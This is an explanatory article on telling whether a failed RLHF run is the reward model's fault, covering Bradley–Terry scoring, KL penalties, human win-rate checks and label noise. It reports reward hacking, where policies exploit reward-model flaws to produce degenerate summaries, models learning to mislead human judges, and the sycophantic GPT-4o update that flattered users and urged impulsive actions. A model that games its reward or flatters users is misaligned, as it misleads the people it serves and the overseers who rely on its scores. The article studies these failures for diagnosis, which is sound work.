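# When a failed RLHF run is the reward model's fault, and how to establish it

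## How RLHF uses a reward model, and where a run can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy begins as a copy of a model that has already learned from written examples how to answer requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of "post-training", the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

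During a run, engineers watch the average score that the policy earns from the reward model. The score rises if the optimiser works, but it can rise for the whole run and still leave people with a model they like no better than the old one, or like less. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training the same policy under two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy went on improving while the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already reported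 the same problem with human judges, whose liking for the policy's summaries first rose and then fell as optimisation went on.

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. It is meant to stand in for the gold reward, which is people's judgement or, in simulations, the score from a larger reward model. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward starts to fall.

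A faulty reward model is the obvious explanation for a failed RLHF run, but several other problems can produce the same symptoms. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what each training stage does.

### From preferences to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The team hired about 40 contractors, whose work included writing demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations to get the starting model.

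The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. The team trained the reward model on these pairs. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as the score.

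In the last stage, the policy received about 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. It wrote a response to each one, the reward model scored the response, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The labellers' preferences reach the policy only through the reward model. Most of the response pairs used to train that reward model came from supervised models, and only some came from policies that had already been through PPO. As training proceeds, the on-policy outputs (the responses the policy itself writes) can drift away from anything the labellers compared. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a team can repeat the last two stages, collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy, which reduces this drift but requires more labelling.

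Some methods skip part of the usual RLHF process. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### The two formulas

Reward models of the classic type rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

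P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means that the first response wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss on a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below, so pairs ranked in the wrong order dominate training. After training, people usually report the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, but that gap affects PPO's updates, so two reward models with the same accuracy can change a policy in quite different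 ways.

The second formula gives the reward that PPO actually maximises. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, with π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, it reads

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A response loses β points if the policy is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the starting model to write it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's output distribution has moved. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer, and stops it from producing text too unlike what the reward model saw in training.

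How much protection this gives depends on β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, includes the exact solution for an ideal optimiser. The odds between two responses end up as the starting model's odds multiplied by e raised to the score gap divided by β. With β at 1, a one-point gap multiplies the odds by 2.7. With β at 0.1 it multiplies them by about 22,000. Real runs stop well short of the ideal solution, but the direction holds: with a weak penalty, a modest scoring error can become something the policy does nearly every time. (It also matters whether a team's reward curve shows r or R, since the penalty can hide part of a rise in r.)

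### What the scores can be compared with

Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a reward model scores "Canberra" 1.2 and "Sydney" −0.8. Another prompt asks for a short poem about the sea, and the model scores two candidate poems 5.0 and 3.0. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the model predicts in both that about 88% of judges would choose the higher-scoring response.

Adding 100 to both poem scores would leave every gap, and therefore the loss, unchanged. No preference pair in the data could reveal the change, because labellers only compared poem with poem and capital with capital. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. In an analogy from *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using these scores across different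 kinds of request is a bit like running one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so a negative score does not mean that an answer is bad. Teams set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

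In theory none of this harms the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a proof that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Such additions can still make training unstable, because the updates become noisy without a correction for each prompt's general level. They can also mislead anyone reading the curve. Suppose the policy always answers "Canberra" and always writes the better poem, and the original scores apply. A batch with equal numbers of the two prompts averages 3.1, while a batch with three poems for every capital averages 4.05. The curve can therefore rise by almost a point when the policy has not changed. Comparing the policy's scores with the starting model's is informative only if both have answered the same prompts.

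### What counts as failure

A run has failed when people judge the policy's outputs to be no better than the starting model's. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which judges prefer one model's response to the other's. A win rate of 50% means no gain. Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against a baseline that had only the supervised training.

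Stiennon and colleagues mostly compared their policies with human-written summaries. This is a fair test of whether a system is any good, but a weaker test of whether RLHF helped, because a starting model that already beat the human summaries could get worse during RLHF and still beat them. Lower benchmark scores are a real drawback, but a run that causes them can still do what people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, while labellers clearly preferred the outputs.

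That a rising reward can accompany a failed run surprises people because so much of the practice assumes otherwise. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, gave the problem an early name, objective mismatch. They borrowed the term from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its surroundings and then plans with it, and in which a more accurate model does not always mean better performance on the task. In RLHF, they argue, the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation are three numerically separate things that engineers treat as if they moved together. They trace the mismatch to a habit of reading any rise in reward as an improvement in the model, to evaluations that cover only part of what users do, and to the assumption that a model trained to predict preferences will also serve as a good target for optimisation. (Readers may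 meet the phrase in another sense: Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, use it for the gap between predicting internet text and doing what a user wants.)

The position paper *The Alignment Ceiling* usefully recommends holding one part fixed while studying another, since otherwise the reward, the evaluation and the preference data confound each other. It offers no test for deciding which connection broke in a particular run.

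### Five places where the fault can lie

The fault can lie in the human labels, the reward model's fit to those labels, the optimiser or the code, the prompts, or the final evaluation.

Careful labellers can still produce labels that are wrong for the purpose. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which labellers judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers had in mind. The labellers liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Even a reward model that predicted these labels perfectly would not have helped.

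Poor fit is the reward model's fault in the strict sense. According to Lambert, the model may be unable to represent the preferences at all, or it may have overfitted its training comparisons. Limited coverage in the training data makes both problems worse. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that a reward model trained on limited feedback will assign inaccurate values to inputs unlike its training data, and the policy's new outputs are often such inputs. The errors frequently involve a surface cue, meaning a feature such as length, formatting or flattery that raises the score without making the response better.

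The reward model loss printed in *The Alignment Ceiling* swaps the chosen and rejected scores. Implementing it as printed would produce a reward model that gives higher scores to the responses people rejected. PPO would then optimise those scores, so the reward curve could look excellent while the outputs were terrible. Accuracy on held-out pairs would reveal this coding fault, because it would be well below 50%, but faults inside PPO are harder to detect.

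The prompts can be at fault when they ask for things that the reward model cannot score reliably. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a varied preference dataset. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. *Rufus-Air* also reports that prompts with complex constraints were unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response had met them. The final run used simpler conversational prompts instead. The problem came from pairing the harder prompts with this reward model, so one could fairly blame the reward model too, since a better one might have coped with them.

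A run can also appear to fail because the final evaluation favours different behaviour from the training. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. In principle, a policy trained under the first instruction could lose marks under the second for behaviour that its training rewarded. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who judge the finished model may not share the preferences of those who labelled the pairs, so the same problem can arise even when the instructions match.

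### Where learned rewards remain in use

Much reinforcement learning in 2026 uses no reward model of this kind. When a program can check an answer, by matching a number or running tests, developers use the result of the check as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, partly because a policy can more easily find flaws in a learned score. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which every prompt had a programmatic check. The developers therefore trained no reward model, fearing that its noise could dominate the training signal.

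Open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check, so developers still use learned rewards for it. The shipped Rufus-Air model is the output of an RLHF stage that used an openly available reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system that combines rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following with a generative reward model for tasks that can't be verified. A generative reward model writes out a judgement before giving its verdict, and this one compares each response with a fixed reference answer. Other developers use a general-purpose language model as judge, or a written rubric. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that all these methods reduce quality to a single number, so the policy still has a proxy to exploit.

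Some runs combine the two kinds of reward, using a reward model for open-ended prompts and direct checks for prompts with checkable answers. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, finished its training with such a stage. A single reward curve for such a run can rise entirely because of the checkable prompts while reward on the open-ended ones stays flat, so the reward model's scores need to be plotted separately.

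## Showing that reward scores and human judgement have diverged

Before blaming the reward model for a failed run, a team has to show that reward scores rose while people's liking for the outputs did not. The most direct way is to ask people to compare the policy's outputs with its starting model's at several points in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this test as rigorous but slow and expensive. It also introduces a warning sign that needs no new human labels.

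### Comparing checkpoints with the starting model

The team saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and sets aside a few hundred prompts that resemble the training prompts but are not used in training. The starting model and each checkpoint answer every prompt under the same sampling settings, because the settings alone can change which responses people prefer. Bai and colleagues found that people preferred their RLHF models' responses without top-p sampling, a common setting that rules out unlikely words. Judges then see a checkpoint's response and the starting model's response to the same prompt, in random order and without labels, and pick the better one.

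The same judges should compare all the checkpoints in one shuffled batch. If the early checkpoints go out in March and the late ones in May, a change in the judges' standards can look like a change in the policy. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including one fixed comparison in most batches, between their supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. A shift in that result would have meant that the labellers' standards had changed, but the result stayed roughly constant.

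The results go on a chart with training steps along the bottom and three lines: the average reward model score (without the KL penalty), the KL divergence from the starting model, and the human win rate. If the score and human judgement have diverged, the score keeps climbing while the win rate flattens or falls. The KL line shows how far the policy had moved when the win rate stopped rising.

No single KL value marks the point where reward scores and human judgement diverge. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from their starting models. Their two final PPO policies were 14 and 18 nats away, while picking the best of 512 samples corresponds to only 5.2 nats. KL is therefore a poor guide when comparing runs that used different methods.

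Measuring the reward on held-out prompts cannot replace human judgement. It would catch a policy that had merely memorised good answers to its training prompts, but Lambert distinguishes that kind of overfitting from overoptimisation, in which the policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts too. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes saving PPO checkpoints and evaluating them on validation data every 200 steps, and keeping the one with the best reward score, as a precaution against overoptimisation. But if the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, the checkpoint that exploits it most may well have the best score.

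### Turning score gaps into a predicted win rate

A chart of rising scores and a flat win rate is suggestive, but the two lines have different units. The Bradley–Terry formula puts them on the same scale. For each prompt, the team subtracts the score of the starting model's response from the score of the policy's response, and converts the gap into a probability. The average of these probabilities is the win rate that the reward model predicts:

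predicted win rate = (1/N) Σ σ( r(xᵢ, policy's response) − r(xᵢ, starting model's response) )

If the reward model scores the policy's response 2.0 higher than the comparison response on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the policy's response in about 88% of comparisons. If they prefer it in only 45%, scores and human judgement have diverged by 43 percentage points.

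The probabilities must be averaged, not the gaps. A very large gap on one prompt can add almost nothing to the win rate, because the policy can win that comparison only once. These three sets of prompts all have an average gap of 2.0:

| Gaps between policy and starting model | Average gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on every prompt | 2.0 | 88% |
| 4 on half the prompts, 0 on the other half | 2.0 | 74% |
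| 6 on half the prompts, −2 on the other half | 2.0 | 56% |

A team that put the average gap straight into the formula would predict an 88% win rate in every case. In the last case, an observed win rate of 55% would then look like a serious divergence, even though it is almost exactly what the reward model predicts.

The prediction also assumes that, on ordinary response pairs with a gap of 2, people prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked this by grouping held-out pairs by score gap and counting how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. If a team runs the same check and finds a rate of only 75% for pairs with a gap of 2, its reward model is overconfident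 in general, and the team should lower its prediction for the run. But if the gap is 2 on every prompt, this correction can only move the prediction towards 50%, not below it, so it can't explain an observed 45%.

The reward scores must come from the same responses that people judged. Bai and colleagues used Elo scores, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, to compare predicted and actual preferences for snapshots of their final assistants. The scores logged during training significantly overestimated the ratings based on crowdworkers' choices. But the logged scores came from single replies added to existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers had held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers scored those conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. That part came from the difference between the two sets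 of prompts, so it was not evidence of a fault in the reward model.

Large gaps in reward score also warrant some suspicion. Bai and colleagues point out that if A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 98% of the time. Human preferences may not add up this way, even when the predictions for A against B and B against C are both right.

### How many comparisons are enough

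A win rate from a sample of prompts comes with sampling error. For an observed win rate p from n comparisons, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. An observed 45% gives these intervals:

| Comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 | about 38% to 52% |
| 800 | about 41.5% to 48.5% |

Two hundred comparisons are enough to show that the scores and the judges disagree, because they easily rule out the predicted 88%. They also rule out anything more than a small real gain over the starting model. They are not enough to show that RLHF made the model worse, because the interval includes 50%. Showing that would take about 800 comparisons, and halving the interval again would take 3,200.

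Some published human checks are much smaller. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, reports human preferences on 30 prompts from a single annotator, who was also an author. With 30 comparisons, an observed win rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 68%, so the model could be clearly worse than the baseline or respectably better.

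The formula treats each comparison as independent. If three people judge each of 200 response pairs, the team has 600 judgements but only 200 prompts, so it should not calculate the interval with n = 600. More judges per pair reduce the noise in each verdict, but they can't show how the policy does on untested prompts.

Comparing the final checkpoint with the best earlier one can exaggerate the drop in quality. Suppose a midway checkpoint wins 58% of 200 comparisons and the final one wins 45% of another 200. The 13-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 23 points, so quality probably fell, though by how much is unclear. If the 58% was the highest win rate among ten checkpoints, luck probably raised it, and the true drop is likely to be smaller. The team can check by having people compare those two checkpoints directly on fresh prompts.

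The way ties are counted can change the result more than sampling error does. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blinded comparison between a policy trained with reinforcement learning and its base model. The majority verdict of non-expert annotators gave the trained policy 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, and the rest were ties. A panel of language model judges gave it 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses. If each tie counts as half a win, the policy's win rate is 71% with the annotators and 75% with the model judges. If ties are left out, the rates are 85% and 83%, so the annotators' rate is slightly higher instead of lower.

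The team should decide how to count ties before seeing the results, and the rule should match the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, both when training their reward models and when evaluating policies. A reward model trained that way predicts the winner only for comparisons that have one, so its predictions should be compared with a win rate that excludes ties.

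### What happened when Stiennon and colleagues kept optimising

The best-known human evidence of divergence comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation. To find out how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless, they trained a range of PPO policies against the same reward model, varying only the strength of the KL penalty that held each policy near its starting model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries.

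With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, they preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences, so people were less likely to prefer summaries with higher scores. According to OpenAI's article on the work, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. Policies that scored higher than this produced worse summaries.

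An appendix gives some idea of the distances involved. It lists three policies trained against this reward model:

| KL penalty (β) | KL divergence from the starting model, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the KL penalty let the policy move five times as far from the reference policy. The badly over-optimised policy, whose summaries are in another appendix, had reached a KL divergence of 250.

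The reward model had little basis for scoring text that far out. It was an early version with 1.3 billion parameters, and the appendix's label counts add up to about 47,000 training comparisons. Only about 2,600 of those included a summary from a policy trained with PPO, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats from its own starting model.

The over-optimised summaries are strange, and most of the samples follow the same template. Someone is stubborn about something despite a compromise, this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life "thoght wise", and the writer ends with a sweary plea for change and "pls halp". For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". Another Reddit user, 28 and athletic, asked whether it was too late to start gymnastics. The policy called him a "28yo dude" who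 "stubbornly postponees" the hobby "citing logistics reasons", which his post never mentions. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

Anyone who read ten of these outputs would have known that something was wrong, whatever the reward curve looked like. Reading a random sample from each checkpoint takes very little time and should come before any paid comparison. It may miss subtler failures, because an over-optimised policy can also produce fluent, plausible text that is longer or more formulaic than people want.

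Unlike the checkpoint comparison, this experiment compares separate policies trained under different penalties. It therefore shows how far a policy could be optimised against this reward model before quality fell, but not when a single run went wrong. It also uses the human-written summary as its baseline instead of the starting model. Every policy was compared with the same baseline, so a drop in win rate from one policy to the next still means a drop in quality.

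Scores that don't come from a learned reward model can also diverge from human judgement when optimised. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised their reward models.

### Using a second reward model as a warning sign

Human comparisons are often too slow to guide a run in progress. Bai and colleagues used a faster method that borrows the idea of a test set from machine learning. They randomly split their preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results.

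Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, because each has its own arbitrary zero. The researchers therefore scored several thousand held-out samples with each model and subtracted that model's average from all its scores.

In every case, the train and test models gave similar scores early in training, but the scores later diverged, with the test model's being lower. In the main experiment, this happened after the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. By then, the policy had begun to gain points for features that only the train model rewarded. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

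The check leaves each reward model with only half the training data. This may lower accuracy only slightly, since Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised their reward models' accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. The team also has to plan the split before training. If the reward model in a failed run was trained on every available comparison, the team must either collect new comparisons for a second model or repeat the run with split data.

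A growing gap between the two models' scores is good evidence that the policy is exploiting the train model, but continued agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment is not conclusive, because the two models may fail in the same way. Random halves of one dataset come from the same labellers, following the same instructions. If those labellers liked flattery, both models would learn to reward it, and neither would penalise the kind of extreme sycophancy that Lambert describes in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

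The two models can also share a bias from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) suggest that the split-data check may understate the problem for this reason, since both of Bai and colleagues' models had the same pretraining data. To measure the effect, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one saw, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs.

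When one reward model picked the best of several responses, other reward models from the same pretraining run scored that response somewhat lower than it did, and those from different pretraining runs scored it significantly lower still. Making the models larger did not remove the gap. A second reward model built on the same pretrained model will therefore tend to give high scores to outputs that a more independent one would score lower.

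An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward model also understates overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their RLHF policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had not been trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more overoptimisation, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting model.

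Even reward models from different pretraining runs shared some faults. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the outputs from several policies were in list form, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data. When the policy trained against all five reward models together, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the source. Comparing these reward models with one another would not have revealed the faults, because all of them gave such outputs high scores.

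Adding more reward models of the same kind does not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a proof about policies trained on the average of n reward models. If the models' errors cancel out on average, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy instead converges on whatever that bias favours. The second reward model gives a more useful warning sign if it has a different pretrained base and, ideally, is trained on comparisons from different labellers.

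### Human ratings in recent runs

Much of the human evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from comparing finished models rather than successive checkpoints of one run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that human evaluation is expensive and can't provide timely scores during training. The paper's most realistic test used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare the initial policy with checkpoints from steps 79 and 158.

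A language model judge is quick, but it may favour the same answers as the reward model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports both human and language model evaluations of seven models, including several trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards. People's rankings largely agreed with the language model judge's, except on a policy trained against a general-purpose reward model, which people marked down because its answers were too wordy. Someone relying on the automatic judge would have missed this problem, even though a policy trained against a reward model is the kind this check is meant for.

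Reward scores and human judgement do sometimes agree. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a chatbot's users will give a response a "Love" reaction. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions among live users. With only ten points, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower figure is a strong relationship. The scores were therefore a good guide to which versions were better, which is what a team needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. They may still have misstated the size of each improvement, since tripling every gain would leave the correlation unchanged. According to the paper, slower signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are also much harder to predict.

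In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of generative reward models. Every ten steps, they evaluated each policy with both the reward model that was training it and a larger, fixed reference model, which they used in place of human judges. In one run, the policy's Elo rating from the reference model peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460.

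A fall of that size means the policy at step 460 would win only about 15% of comparisons with its earlier best version, according to the reference model. By then its rating was also slightly below the 542 that a policy trained on an off-the-shelf judge's verdicts had at the same step.

The reference model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with the voters on 79% of held-out pairs of these stories. Raychev and colleagues caution that this does not establish its reliability on stories written by the policies. Human readers therefore still need to check the decline in this run by comparing stories from the peak snapshot with stories from step 460.

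## Checking that the human judgement is a sound yardstick

A gap between reward scores and human judgement is evidence against the reward model only if the judges are reliable and are judging what the team actually wanted. Judges who choose almost at random will give any policy a win rate near 50%, while judges who consistently apply the wrong standard can give a high win rate to a policy that the team should not release.

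This leaves two faults to tell apart. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers truly want (such as a correct answer), the approval of people with limited time, and the score used in training. If the reward model mispredicts its labellers and gives high scores to responses they would reject, there is a gap between score and approval. If it predicts them well but they reward the wrong thing, the gap is between approval and what the developers want. A more accurate reward model can't close this second gap and would only make the policy better at the wrong thing.

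A second panel of judges can show whether the labellers' standard is at fault in a failed run. The team gives the same response pairs to its ordinary labellers and to a few people with more expertise and no time limit. If both groups dislike the policy's high-scoring responses, the labellers' standard is probably not to blame. If the labellers like them and the panel doesn't, the labels are at fault.

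Sound labels don't guarantee a sound reward model. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and a simulated annotator who never made a mistake. The reward model and the policy still ended up far from the optimum. The researchers attributed this to thin data coverage and disturbances in training.

### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

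People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so no reward model can match every label. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach is called the noise ceiling, and a team can estimate it from how often two judges agree.

Suppose that every pair has one truly better response, that every judge picks it with the same probability q, and that judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

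agreement = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two judges agree 73% of the time, the probability q that each judge picks the better response is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would therefore match a single judge's label only about 84% of the time.

The same reasoning can correct a reward model's measured accuracy for label noise, if the model's mistakes are also independent of the labellers'. If q is 0.84, a reward model that matches 70% of labels picks the better response about 79% of the time. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, includes a version of this calculation for three-way judgements. Its annotators agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. Correcting for these errors raises a model's agreement with them from 60.3% to 68.9%.

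These assumptions are strong. Suppose instead that judges always agree on 46% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling would be 73% instead of 84%, because no reward model can predict a coin toss. The formula also counts agreement as accuracy even when judges share a mistake, such as favouring long answers.

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on their summarisation task in several ways, leaving out comparisons in which someone was indifferent:

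| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labeller with researcher, on summaries from one supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researcher with researcher, on the same kind of summaries | 73% ± 4 |
| Labeller with labeller, on the training data | 72% |
| Researcher with researcher, after discussing the cases | about 95% |

The first two rates are too close to show a real difference, so these labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. On a subset of the training data, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. The formula predicts a rise to about 78%, and the coin-toss version predicts none, so independent mistakes seem to explain much of the disagreement. But agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller and the difficulty of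 the comparison, so the true ceiling is probably somewhat lower than the formula's.

A team can test this on its own data by having five people judge each pair. If pairwise agreement is 73%, all five should agree on about 42% of pairs under the formula, and on about 49% under the coin-toss version. Three judges aren't enough, because with only two options the pairwise rate determines how often all three agree under either version.

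A reward model can agree with labellers as often as they agree with each other and still fall short of the ceiling. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and the labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model was about as good as one more labeller, but the formula gives a ceiling of 79% when labellers agree with each other that often.

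Random mistakes affect the win rate too, pulling it towards 50%, but they can't turn a real win into a loss. With a 16% error rate, a true win rate of 70% would appear as about 64%. The win rate predicted from reward scores needs no correction for this, because a reward model trained on single labels already predicts the noisy choices of single judges. It should be compared with single votes rather than majority votes, because if 70% of people would prefer a response, the majority of three judges will prefer it about 78% of the time.

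### Labellers who preferred copied sentences

Labellers' standards can differ greatly from researchers', as they did in the earlier summarisation project that Stiennon and colleagues wanted to improve on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 60,000 human labels to summarise Reddit posts, and another to summarise news articles. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news.

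The models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Simply copying the first three sentences beat the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time, respectively, and also beat the trained models.

The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained only on human-written examples. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it let them work quickly. Collecting labels continuously during training made quality control harder, and the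 team missed the problem.

Labellers who agree with each other more than with the researchers may be following a standard of their own. There is a possible sign of this in choices between four Reddit summaries, where chance agreement is 25%. According to an appendix, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time, and researchers and labellers agreed 38% of the time. The evidence is weak here, because the 38% has a margin of 5 points and the main text reports the same rate as 46%.

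The labellers liked the copied summaries, so a win rate from the same pool of labellers could not have revealed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the model has learned what the labellers reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with a far larger group of judges, the users of ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

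OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

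OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good overall, and in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the positive results. It released the model on the basis of those results, and later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

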